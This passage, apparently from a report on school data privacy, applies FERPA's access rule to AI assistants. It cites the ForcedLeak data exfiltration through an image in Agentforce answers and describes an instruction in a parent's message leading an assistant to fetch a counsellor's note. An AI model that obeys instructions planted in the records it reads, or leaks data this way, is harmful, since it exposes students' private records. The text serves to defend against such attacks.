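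Developers may also misjudge which properties an agent has. Before ForcedLeak showed that an image in an answer could carry data out, a company that gave Agentforce no email function might have thought the agent could not communicate externally. The rule is still useful as a first check, because applying it requires a supplier to list what its assistant reads, can reach and can do. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to giving agents as few privileges as possible.

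### The access rule in FERPA

FERPA already requires American schools to use "reasonable methods" to ensure that school officials see only the records in which they have legitimate educational interests, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *What must educational agencies or institutions do*. A school can use physical or technological controls. If it relies on an administrative policy instead, it must make sure the policy works.

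An outside supplier can also count as a school official under the rule if it meets certain conditions. One condition is that the institution directly controls how the supplier uses and maintains the records (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

FERPA's access rule does not mention AI assistants, but it requires staff to have a legitimate interest in a record, even if their account can already open it. A registrar who asks for this week's absences has an obvious interest in the attendance records. It is hard to see what legitimate interest would justify the assistant also fetching a counsellor's note because of an instruction in a parent's message. Giving the assistant a separate account for each kind of question would follow the rule more closely than giving it all of the registrar's access.

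An administrative policy also restrains an assistant less reliably than it restrains staff. A school can tell a registrar not to open counselling notes without a reason and can discipline one who does. If it puts the same policy in an assistant's prompt, text in a record may override it. *Ask the FERPA Professors*, an advice column from AACRAO, the American association of registrars and admissions officers, says that an audit of access permissions would generally count as a reasonable way to enforce limits on access. Such an audit could also cover the assistant's database accounts and tools.
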